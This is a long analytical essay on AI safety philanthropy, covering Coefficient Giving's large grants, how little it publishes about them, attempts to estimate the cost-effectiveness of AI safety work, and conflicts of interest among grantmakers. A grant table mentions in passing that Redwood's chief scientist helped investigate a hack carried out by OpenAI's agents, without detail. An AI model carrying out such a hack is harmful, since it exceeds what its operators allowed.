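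Redwood's grants have since become much larger. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. In its September 2026 post about scaling up its AI work, Coefficient Giving said it had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, but did not make clear whether this included the $36 million. The table gives the funder's stated reasons for that grant and for five other large ones.

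| Grant | Amount | What the funder said about it |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, May 2025 | $23.6 million over two years | It trains and mentors AI safety researchers and introduces them to others in Berkeley |
| FAR.AI, September 2025 | $28.7 million over three years | The money will expand its technical research team |
| Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | It is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that will scale up rigorous alignment research |
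| Redwood Research, 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | It pioneered important lines of research, and its chief scientist helped investigate a hack by OpenAI's agents |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68 million over three years | It is roughly tripling its capacity and adding work on the economics of AI |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | $10 million to start | It will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

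The last four descriptions come from the September post, which gives no cost-effectiveness estimate for any of those grants. It explains why Coefficient Giving wants to give more and decide faster, and it names the staff who recommended the Redwood and Epoch grants. But a post announcing faster grantmaking doesn't need to make a full case for each grant, and staff may have made estimates that the post doesn't include.

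The first two descriptions survive in copies made by an independent database, the Longterm Wiki (2026). It marks its own source check of the MATS entry as failed, so that entry's wording is less certain than the rest. In Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, the description is a single paragraph about what the programme offers, with no figure for how many people it had trained or how many of them had gone on to work in AI safety. Those figures would be natural to publish about a training programme, and they wouldn't require guessing the probability of a catastrophe.

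Even an entry with only a name and an amount has some value. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* lists several principal supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. If its total includes the $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving, nearly all of the money may have come from that one funder, which a reader could not have guessed from the headline.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is more informative than the funder's sentence about the grant. The group explained that $108 million is firm and that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first. The money will pay for researchers, computing and some grants to others. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution aims either to make faster progress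 towards alignment methods that deserve high confidence or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

This is enough for outsiders to ask sensible questions, but not to answer them. The announcement gives no hiring target, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether Resolution has earned the $52 million. It also doesn't explain why $160 million was a better amount than $80 million, or what else the money might have bought. This is the funder's largest AI safety grant, and Coefficient Giving presents it as an example of its new willingness to make large bets from the start. It would be an obvious candidate for a detailed write-up under the 2016 policy, which reserved them for grants that represented the funder's strategy.

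### The Long-Term Future Fund's short notes

Other funders of AI safety work often publish less than Open Philanthropy. In Grilo's comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up to distribute Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, described most of its grants in a few words. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote roughly as much as Open Philanthropy, though one commenter suspected that it had left out many of its grants.

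The Long-Term Future Fund is a useful comparison because its managers have explained why they write so little about their grants. It is one of four funds run by EA Funds, and mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Grilo found that the median description in EA Funds' database was 15 words. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used to write fairly detailed reasons for each grant, when the fund made only 27 in a round, but by 2024 it was making about 200 a year. One report covered 327 grantees in about 13,000 words, with a few paragraphs on 15 grants and a sentence on each of the others.

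An EA Funds employee replied that long reports on hundreds of grants weren't feasible, because covering every grant would take 500 to 1,000 pages a year. EA Funds had two full-time employees and some contractors, and this employee was about the only one with both the time and the inclination to write for the public. The employee asked critics which existing posts to drop to make room for the reports.

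Grilo had compared EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities and publishes a long report on the idea behind each one. He calculated that Charity Entrepreneurship published 82 words for every $1,000 it gave, and EA Funds 1.6. The employee objected that Charity Entrepreneurship seemed to produce only four to eight such reports a year, with a much larger staff, and that word count is a poor measure of what readers learn. Both objections seem fair, the second because a funder could improve its score just by padding its reports.

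The reply is much weaker for Coefficient Giving. EA Funds had the equivalent of five or six full-time staff, including contractors, so the Long-Term Future Fund alone made more than 30 grants a year for each of them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at about 70, or roughly three of the 2025 grants each. Coefficient Giving's grants are also far larger, averaging about $1.8 million in 2025, while Grilo put the average for the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund at about $43,000. A page of reasons takes about as long to write for a large grant as for a small one, so it adds proportionally much less to the cost of a large grant.

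### Whether it would be worth publishing more

The head of the funder's farm animal welfare programme conceded, in an exchange with Grilo on the same forum, that the complaint about short write-ups was fair. But he thought the drawbacks of longer ones would outweigh the benefits. He said that they take time to write and more time to agree with the grantee, that groups become less willing to share confidential information if they think it will end up online, and that readers quote rough calculations with more confidence than the authors had. He also expected few people to read the write-ups, and most of those readers to have no power to move significant money.

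He supported this with an example. The programme used to publish grantees' applications by default, with their permission. The *Guardian* applied for money for journalism about factory farming, and the meat industry used the application as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only interested in the money. He also found that grantees left things out of applications they knew would be public, or had to write a second version.

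Something similar could easily happen with AI policy, where companies with a lot at stake would want to read an opponent's plans. The danger seems smaller for technical research. Redwood already publishes papers, and it's hard to think of anyone who would gain much from a few more paragraphs on why a funder likes its work.

A commenter on Grilo's post made a different argument against publishing. He predicted that if Open Philanthropy released its internal analyses, somebody would find factual errors in one of them. Others would call the work shoddy and irresponsible and demand to know why nobody had responded, and someone would soon cite the episode in a post about incompetent leaders. He argued that the analysis might still have been adequate for its purpose, since removing every error would take more effort than it was worth. He had seen some of these analyses and thought them "pretty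 good". He wanted all of them to be public, but thought readers would first have to learn to criticise mistakes without condemning the people who made them.

Several people replied that GiveWell's experience suggests the opposite. People criticise its public spreadsheets in detail, and its reputation has survived. One commenter said that the spreadsheets made him take its judgement far more seriously. Another said that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback, and had dropped whole programmes when its original reasons proved too optimistic. He added that Open Philanthropy hadn't avoided criticism by staying silent, because people were already arguing about its decision to fund Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, before it had published even a paragraph on the grant.

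GiveWell's record is good evidence that a funder can disclose its errors and keep its supporters' trust, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy would have gained as much from doing so. People who give through GiveWell often choose it because it publishes its reasoning, whereas Tuna and Moskovitz can see whatever they like without a public write-up. Outsiders can also correct parts of an estimate for malaria nets, such as the price of a net, but an AI grant may not have enough parts like that.

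Grilo argued that a funder backed by a sympathetic billionaire has little to fear from hostile readers. This argument was stronger when nearly all the money came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving now raises substantial sums from other donors, and an embarrassing mistake could put them off.

But the same change weakens the claim that few readers could move much money. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations to the fields it works in. Berger told Smith that people made rich by Anthropic and OpenAI might give away about $40 billion a year. Some of them will want to fund AI safety but won't have 70 staff to advise them, and a public explanation of why Coefficient Giving backed one laboratory and not another would help them. The funder could brief the largest donors in private, as the 2016 policy allowed, but smaller donors and other foundations would probably miss out. Public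 explanations would also help applicants waste less time on proposals the funder was never going to accept.

The remaining objection is staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main thing stopping it from doing more. If each of the 226 grants in 2025 had needed as much work as one of Karnofsky's two posts, or about 35 hours, the total would have been roughly 7,900 hours. That is four people's working year, which would be a lot to ask of a team of 70. If a few paragraphs took three hours for each grant, including time to agree the wording, the total would be under 700 hours, or about a third of one person's year and half a percent of the team's time. Three hours is a guess, but even nine hours per grant would be a modest amount of time relative to $400 million in grants.

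Critics of the short write-ups mostly asked for something on this scale. One pointed out that a write-up can be longer than a paragraph without being a full internal analysis, and that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in 30 pages. Others suggested publishing the application itself, as applicants already do on Manifund, a small platform. Its founder estimated that a reader can get about 70% of what the grantmaker knows from the application, and that at least 80% of applications in the effective altruism community would be suitable for posting. The *Guardian* case is a reason to let applicants refuse publication or remove sensitive passages, and it probably rules out requiring every application to be published.

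Writing up a sample would take even less work. One commenter proposed that a funder choose about 10% of its grants at random, after making its decisions, and write those up properly. The Long-Term Future Fund had already tried something similar, by sorting its grants into tiers and picking some at random from each. Grilo thought a 10% sample would be worth more than half as much as detailed write-ups of everything. He wanted larger grants to have a better chance of selection, though the commenter worried that grantmakers might then take less care over the small ones. A 10% sample of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 would have been about 23 write-ups. Random selection would keep the funder from showing only its best work, as it can when it chooses which grants are interesting enough to explain.

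## Whether AI grants can be given cost-effectiveness estimates

Critics are right that people can estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI grants, because several have published estimates for AI safety work. But these estimates depend on guesses that nobody can check, and in one estimate the highest plausible cost is about 700 times the lowest. Defenders are right that such a figure can't be as useful for judging an AI grant as GiveWell's is for malaria nets. This is a good reason not to demand a reliable cost per life saved, but a funder can still state what it expects a grant to achieve and how anyone could tell whether the grant achieved it.

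### Why Open Philanthropy distrusted the numbers

In December 2016, Karnofsky considered putting a probability on every uncertain question and calculating the value of each kind of giving. He objected that most of the inputs would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and that it was unclear how much weight such a calculation deserved. An estimate is non-robust if a reasonable change to one input can transform the result. Someone who doubts GiveWell's figure for bed nets might halve their effect, which doubles the cost per life saved, but someone who doubts an AI grant might divide its effect by 1,000, and no trial could show that this was unreasonable. Karnofsky put numbers on hens and humans in the same essay, but he thought quantifying work on catastrophic risk was "much more fraught".

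The results of an AI grant are also hard to observe. Trials have compared places with and without malaria nets, so a funder can estimate how many lives nets save without knowing which children they saved. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations had saved over 100,000 lives. Nobody can compare worlds with and without a grant for AI safety. If no catastrophe happens, the grant may have helped prevent one, or there may never have been one to prevent.

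Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, a blog post for Open Philanthropy, that he used to distrust any idea without "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. The history of philanthropy changed his mind, because he found many donors who seemed to have achieved a great deal mainly through reasoning. He still thought feedback was very powerful, and that people should be more careful about projects that lacked it. By his own standard, AI grants needed more care than grants with measurable results.

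In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky said that the case for the risky projects Open Philanthropy looks for takes a lot of discussion, expertise and trust to understand. Many good research grants fit that description, but people who don't already trust the funder have little basis for judging them.

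An AI safety grant that goes wrong might also raise the risk that the funder wanted to lower, whereas a net that fails wastes about $6. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, gives the example that people who warn that AI will be powerful may attract investors who care more about the power than the warning. Sempere noted that people from the community most worried about AI had been involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

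Given these doubts, a precise figure could easily mislead. A donor who sees $3,750 per life for an AI project beside $5,500 for nets may assume that similar evidence supports both. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one participant favoured rough calculations by grantmakers for their own use but thought published figures would mislead less informed donors.

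Together, these objections are strong, but they apply to the judgement behind a grant as well as to the written estimate. Karnofsky's case for spreading the money already relied on a rough estimate of how the worldviews compare, which gives readers less to examine than a calculation would.

### An illustrative grant

Suppose a funder gives $30 million, the same amount that OpenAI received, to a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $3,750 each. The calculation ignores future generations and disasters that would kill only some people. The table shows the results for larger and smaller reductions in risk.

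| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 80,000 | $375 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | $3,750 |
| One in 10 million | 800 | $37,500 |
| One in 100 million | 80 | $375,000 |

Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100 million. At one in a million, the project saves lives for less money than nets do, but at one in 100 million it costs $375,000 per life, nearly 70 times as much as nets. Even that is not extreme by the standards of rich governments. Britain is willing to spend about $1 million to save a life, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*.

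The calculation can also be reversed to find how large a cut in risk would make the grant as cost-effective as a health charity. At an assumed $5,000 per life, the $30 million grant must save 6,000 expected lives, which takes a cut in risk of about one in 1.3 million. GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 and estimates that this will save about 340,000 lives, or one for roughly every $4,300. At that price, the grant must save about 7,000 lives and cut the risk by one in 1.1 million. At the $3,500 to $5,500 per life that GiveWell gives for its four top programmes, the required cut is between one in 930,000 and one in 1.5 million. Uncertainty about the health charities therefore hardly matters here compared with uncertainty about the grant.

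This threshold is low, as defenders can point out, and almost any hopeful guess would meet it. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone need only believe that $30 million removes one part in 114,000 of that danger, or one part in 11,400 if they put the chance at 1%.

Critics can answer that a test almost everything passes is a poor reason to fund anything. But once a funder writes down how much it expects a grant to reduce risk, other people can challenge the estimate. They can ask which decision at which company the money would change, and whether someone else would have paid for the work anyway. They can also compare the estimate with the whole budget. If a $30 million grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026 should, at the same rate, lower it by more than three percentage points. Anyone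 who finds that implausible has to reduce the estimate for the grant or explain why that grant is so much better than the others.

The estimate depends heavily on the chance that a project does harm. If a project will either lower the risk by one in a million or raise it by the same amount, the funder must be about 94% sure that it will help for the grant to match the health charities. If the effect is ten times larger in either direction, 54% is enough. If help and harm are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero however much is at stake. It could therefore be more useful for a funder to examine how a grant might backfire than to refine its guess about the size of the benefit.

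### Beating nets is a low standard for an AI grant

Sempere separates two questions that people often confuse. One is whether an AI project saves lives more cheaply than bed nets, which matters to a donor choosing between AI and global health. The other is whether the project is among the cheapest ways to reduce the risk of extinction, which matters to a donor who has already decided to do that. In his comparison, a good pair of headphones was worth at least $6,000 to him in health and productivity, but he had no reason to pay that much when he could get an excellent pair for under $500.

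Sempere measures projects by their cost per "basis point", a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of extinction. To find the most that anyone should pay, he imagined a project on the scale of a world war, with 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk from 100% to zero. This comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. The illustrative grant that lowers the risk by one in a million also costs $3 billion per basis point. It saves lives slightly more cheaply than nets, but it is at the limit of what he would consider funding.

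To estimate the price at which funders should be eager to give, he divided all the money available for reducing extinction risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. This gave about $5.4 million per basis point, about 550 times cheaper than the illustrative grant. Both thresholds are rough, and the second rises as more money becomes available. But if they are even close, AI grants would easily have been more cost-effective than nets even without counting future generations, while matching other AI grants could have been much harder.

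### Estimates that people have published

Sempere also estimated the cost-effectiveness of AI safety research itself. He reasoned from the whole field to the individual researcher, because the effect of one person is too small to picture. He used four inputs:

- The field had reduced the risk of extinction by 0.01% to 2%.
- It consisted of 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each person cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
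- They had worked for 3 to 7 years on average.

The result was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Dividing by 800,000, which is 0.01% of the people now alive, gives a cost per life of between $2 and $1,600.

The most important input is the least well supported. Sempere chose 0.01% because he thought the field's effect was not completely insignificant, and 2% because anything above 5% seemed clearly too high. SoGive added that the true effect could be larger, the field smaller, the cost per person higher and the average career much shorter.

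The results of Sempere's simulation vary so widely that arithmetically correct ways of summarising them give very different costs. The median was $27 million per basis point of risk reduced. The mean was $94 billion, because in a few runs the field achieved almost nothing, which made the cost per basis point enormous. A funder that wants the most expected good should average the risk reduced per dollar, which gives about $7 million per basis point.

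In the forum discussion about a longtermist evaluator, one participant measured the value of AI safety work in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance that AI destroys humanity. He supposed that 3,000 years of researchers' work had solved 1% of the technical problem of controlling AI, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needed. On those assumptions, a year's work by an average graduate of MATS, the training programme, was worth about 1.6 microdooms. For a campaign to regulate large AI projects, he guessed a 4% chance of passing a law and a 1% cut in risk if it passed, which comes to 400 microdooms.

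He called both estimates "terrible", and added that the industry might gain control of its regulators, in which case the law would raise the risk by 5% instead. That change takes the campaign from an expected 3.2 million lives saved to 16 million lost. He still thought such estimates were better than nothing, and that ten hours' work on each could narrow them a good deal. Another participant doubted this, partly because it was unclear what solving "50%" of the problem would mean for the risk.

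The table puts these estimates on one scale, along with two others that Sempere collected. Linch, a forum user, made a gut judgement about longtermist grants, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a figure in a podcast interview. The MATS row combines the microdoom estimate with Sempere's figures for a researcher's annual cost.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Cost per living person saved |
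|---|---|---|
| A year's work by a MATS graduate | $4 million to $9 million | $5 to $11 |
| AI safety research (Sempere) | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,600 |
| Longtermist grants (Linch) | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| Open Philanthropy's figure (Cotra) | $20 billion | $25,000 |

The first three beat nets even at their most expensive, but this is weak evidence that AI safety is cost-effective. At the geometric midpoints of Sempere's other ranges, the field had cost roughly $800 million. To match nets, it had to have lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points. The lowest reduction he considered likely was 0.01 points, so his inputs almost guaranteed a result that favoured AI.

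Cotra's figure of $200 trillion for saving the world matters because it came from the funder. Open Philanthropy had evidently tried to estimate this cost, so its staff didn't regard such estimates as meaningless. The figure works out to $25,000 for each person now alive, which is competitive with bed nets only if future generations are also counted. Sempere thought it showed what it would take to beat global development work, but he didn't think a funder with a limited budget should pay that much.

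Other researchers have estimated the value of the cause as a whole. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who calculated that the United States should spend 1% to 8% of GDP each year on reducing AI risk. Jones started from what American policymakers will pay to prevent a death, which is far more than GiveWell's charities need to prevent one. His result supports spending more on AI risk, but it doesn't help funders choose between grants.

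### A model that compares AI with nets

The research group Rethink Priorities (2026) has compared AI safety with global health on the same scale. Its Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among other funds, including a GiveWell fund and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. Researchers estimate what each fund achieves with an extra dollar. They then score the results under 14 worldviews, which differ in how they value animals, the far future and risky bets, and combine the scores into one allocation. The fund gave out more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

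So AI grants can be compared with bed nets, at least under 14 stated sets of assumptions. Five of the original 14 sets, with 30% of the total weight, excluded effects more than 100 years away, which let the researchers take the far future seriously without letting it decide the whole allocation.

The inputs that matter most to estimates for AI are among the weakest. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that nobody knows how to divide the risk of extinction among AI, biological threats and nuclear war, and that small changes in those shares can redirect much of the money. It is also uncertain how much a particular project can lower any of these risks. Some choices are a matter of taste, such as discounting the top 2.5% of a fund's simulated results and counting the rest in full. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that its split among the catastrophic risk funds deserves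 less confidence than its other splits.

Publishing the model helped readers find out which guesses mattered. One reader asked about a 40% cut that the May 2026 version made to the value of all work outside AI, to account for the chance that AI would make that work pointless. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that he had settled on 40% after informally asking several people. He added that raising the cut to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI, because attitudes to risk and diminishing returns also affected the result. Rethink Priorities has been preparing a fuller analysis of how the allocation changes with the inputs.

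Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* concedes that a single allocation can look more certain than it is, and that many similar allocations are probably just as defensible. The group publishes one anyway because a fund has to decide where each dollar goes. Coefficient Giving has to decide too, and when it accepts one AI proposal and turns down another, it has compared them, even if it can't say how much better the first is.

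The model still scores only the Frontier AI Fund as a whole, not its individual grants. The fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the report on those payments to people who might give more than $100,000. In a reply to Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a Longview employee said that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it looks for opportunities in AI. At least one other adviser in the field therefore finds such estimates worth making, though most of the public can't see them.

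### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Trazzi had asked whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Michael Dickens, another forum user, answered that anyone making them would have to invent some of the numbers, that readers would disagree about those numbers, and that changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. He knew of only one attempt, a set of models that Sempere built in 2021.

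Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, gave further reasons in a personal capacity. She said the field changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can use studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. She also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.

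Her argument is persuasive against a permanent ranking of AI charities, but weaker against an estimate for a single grant, because the funder has to decide with what it knows at the time. The estimate would still be a useful record of what the staff believed, even after the facts had changed.

Some obstacles have little to do with uncertainty. The forum user Larks compared AI safety organisations every year until 2021, without measuring their impact. Larks later wrote that the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and it was never clear how many people it helped. Another participant in the discussion about a longtermist evaluator had taken early steps towards starting one but found too little interest from funders. The adviser Founders Pledge has made more progress by starting with problems such as climate change and nuclear war, where people agree more about what would help.

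### Measuring something closer to the grant

A funder that can't estimate lives saved can often measure an earlier step toward saving them. In September 2025, Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* compared channels by the minutes people spent watching per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. It began with videos because the figures were easy to get. A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argued that minutes watched are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to make people act. That is a real weakness, but because the measure was published, the critic could name the faulty step and suggest others.

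Early steps are more informative when we know how they lead to the goal. A researcher at the NAO, a project to detect pandemics sooner, listed questions that his team could test now, such as how well it could find known viruses in genetic sequencing data. A sceptic replied that estimating how many deaths this would prevent still takes several guesses, including how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus and how much early warning would help. Both were right, since the tests can show whether the project works as a detector, but estimating the value of a working detector still depends on those guesses.

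The effects of training programmes are easier to measure than those of most other AI grants. Sempere suggested comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. If the two groups are otherwise similar, later differences in their careers are probably due to the programme. This would show whether MATS produces researchers who would not have entered the field anyway, but not whether their research makes AI safer. Because the numbers are small, he proposed combining several years' intakes.

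Dated forecasts suit projects with no such comparison group. Before approving the money for Resolution, for example, staff could have forecast a 70% chance that it would employ 50 researchers by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance that an AI company would use one of its methods by 2029. Those numbers are invented, but outsiders could check real forecasts without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Forecasts would also show when a grant's supporters expect no observable results for years. The main danger is that staff will choose easy targets, or favour projects whose progress is easy to count.

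Other methods make the disagreements easier to see without settling them. Neel Nanda, replying to Trazzi, suggested estimates that apply only under stated assumptions, such as what an extra million dollars would do given a particular view of AI risk. Readers could then use the estimate for the view closest to their own. Giving a range is more candid than giving a single figure, but a range from serious harm to enormous benefit won't help anyone decide unless it also shows which assumption produces the harm.

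Ranking grants, as Open Philanthropy did after the collapse of FTX, doesn't require a common unit. It can show that one AI grant is better than another, but not that either is worth making. Sempere would ask several people how many times more valuable one project is than another, and use their answers to place all the projects on a scale. This captures more than a ranking does, but it takes a lot of time and still measures opinions.

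Nobody can calculate, in a way that would convince someone who doubts the inputs, whether Resolution's $160 million will do more good than the roughly 29,000 lives it could save through nets. But a funder can compare an AI grant with the next best one, state the smallest effect that would justify it, consider how it might do harm, and record what should happen by when. These steps depend heavily on the judgement of the person doing them, so who that person is and whether they have a stake in the answer matter more for AI grants than for nets.

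## Who judged the grants and their ties to grantees

Staff and advisers who assessed AI grants often knew the people who received them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, and until August 2017 it publicly disclosed these relationships for each grant. Since then it has collected the information privately, so outsiders can't tell how often a grant goes to an investigator's friend or former employer. There is good evidence that ties were common in the early years, but much less evidence that the ties changed which grants Open Philanthropy approved.

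In 2016 Open Philanthropy conceded that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". It added that staff were at much greater risk of not being objective when they struggled to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

### Four kinds of tie

People who complain about conflicts of interest in AI grantmaking may have quite different problems in mind.

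| Tie | Example | What could go wrong | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | An investigator assesses a grant to a housemate | The investigator wants a particular person to get the money | A colleague takes over the decision |
| Professional | An adviser works for the applicant, or hopes to | The adviser goes easy on a past or future employer | Withdrawal for current employers, disclosure for past ones |
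| Financial | A staff member, spouse or donor owns shares in an AI company | A grant that affects the company also affects somebody's wealth | Sale of the shares, or no part in related decisions |
| Intellectual | Investigator and applicant learned the subject from the same people | Everyone overlooks the same mistake | Reviewers who start from other assumptions |

Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision because of a personal or financial interest, works well for personal ties because the colleague who takes over usually doesn't have the same ties. It does little about shared assumptions, because that colleague probably holds them too. Disclosure doesn't help much with shared assumptions either, since few people would think to declare a belief that everyone in the office holds.

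### How common the ties were

The best evidence comes from the month in which public disclosure ended. riceissa (2017), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 202 Open Philanthropy grants and marked those with a published relationship disclosure. Grouped by cause, the list gives these totals:

| Cause | Grants | Grants with a disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 11 | 6 | 55% |
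| Biosecurity | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Farm animal welfare | 46 | 4 | 9% |
| Criminal justice reform | 64 | 6 | 9% |
| Everything else | 68 | 8 | 12% |

The six AI grants accounted for 83% of the money spent on AI. Most of that was the OpenAI grant, but even without it the share was 46%.

Eleven grants is a small sample, and the figures may exaggerate the difference between causes. A short write-up might have left out a tie that existed, and the AI staff may have been more scrupulous about declaring theirs. The ties also seem to have come from a shared community as much as from AI itself. The grant to 80,000 Hours had a disclosure, and so did both grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking for much the same community.

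A companion set of tables by riceissa (2017) lists the people on the funder's side who had ties to grantees. The only person listed for farm animals was Lewis Bollard, and for criminal justice, Chloe Cockburn. If either had stepped aside, a colleague could have taken over. But when Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, it disclosed ties for six named people. Finding someone else who understood the subject and had no connection to the institute would have been much harder.

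Some people also changed roles. The tables list Dario Amodei and Chris Olah on the funder's side, and both later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

### What the policy requires

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of the internal rules, requires grant investigators to keep a list of relationships and interests that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored, and anyone who supports them financially. Staff can't get into trouble for disclosing too much, but the funder may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

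The legal team then reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator. It can recommend telling the grant's approvers about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the investigator withdraw. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to bias the decision or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. When an investigation begins, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and any steps it requires.

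So recusal is available, but no relationship automatically disqualifies an investigator. The summary does require staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50. The Long-Term Future Fund appears to have had firmer recusal practices. One of its managers described recusal as definite for romantic relationships, very likely for people who work or live together, and probable for close friends. For weaker ties, the default was disclosure without recusal.

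It is sensible to consider whether another reviewer is available, because excluding the only person who understands a proposal helps nobody. But considering this also makes the rule weakest in small fields, where ties are most common.

Telling the approvers about a tie to a grantee may not achieve much either. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) described how approval worked during his two and a half years on the funder's AI governance team. An investigator wrote a recommendation that senior people could support. Even an excellent grant might not look obviously good to a chief executive with many other duties, so much of the investigator's job was to explain the best proposals and argue for them. An approver who learns that the investigator and the applicant are friends will know to be wary, but may not know enough to spot where the recommendation is too favorable.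 An independent reviewer would be a better safeguard in such cases.

The rules have changed slightly since 2025. Under the earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the legal team drew up a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. The team now "recommends" measures, but this change may only be editorial, because the current text still refers to required steps elsewhere. The earlier version also gave examples, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The current version omits these examples and adds a section that discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers instead.

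Both versions apply to "team members". It is unclear whether that includes outside advisers, and several of the people in the 2017 disclosures were advisers. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies, a more conventional foundation, explicitly applies to employees, directors, committee members and advisers appointed by the board.

### How disclosure became private

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that Open Philanthropy replaced public disclosure with internal disclosure in August 2017 and did not require staff with conflicts of interest to step aside. Both claims are correct. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* confirms the date and explains that the people deciding on a grant consider any relationships before approving it. Naik's personal page about the funder, *Open Philanthropy Project*, lists a Facebook post about the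 change dated 30 August.

Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, which would have strengthened the commenter's point. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant. It explained that its views on what was worth sharing had evolved and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees for no good purpose.

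The privacy concern is legitimate, because a public disclosure can tell strangers who is dating whom, and an applicant for a small research grant hasn't agreed to that. In the same forum discussion, someone asked another participant to delete a reference to a couple who had not made their relationship public. But privacy is a much weaker argument against disclosing professional and financial ties, since publishing that an adviser to the funder works for the grantee probably wouldn't embarrass anyone.

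The funder also argued that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would make it miss some of its best chances to do good. Few critics ask it to refuse all such grants, though, and it could take the connected investigator off a grant and still fund it.

### Shares in Anthropic

Financial ties have become far more important since 2017, mainly because of Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market listing ever.

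Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length from a *New York Times* report. According to that report, he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell whether it is Good Ventures or another body that pays for AI grants.

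If the shares belong to a foundation that pays for AI safety work, its budget for that work will grow when Anthropic does well, even though nobody gets richer personally. Some of that work could hurt Anthropic, for example by exposing faults in its models or supporting stricter laws.

One forum commenter thought it "a big stretch" to call the investment a conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy, because the money didn't go through the organisation. That argument is reasonable for a grant to a university laboratory with no connection to Anthropic. It is less convincing for grants to groups that test AI companies' products or campaign on how governments should regulate them, because Open Philanthropy's main donor had a stake in Anthropic.

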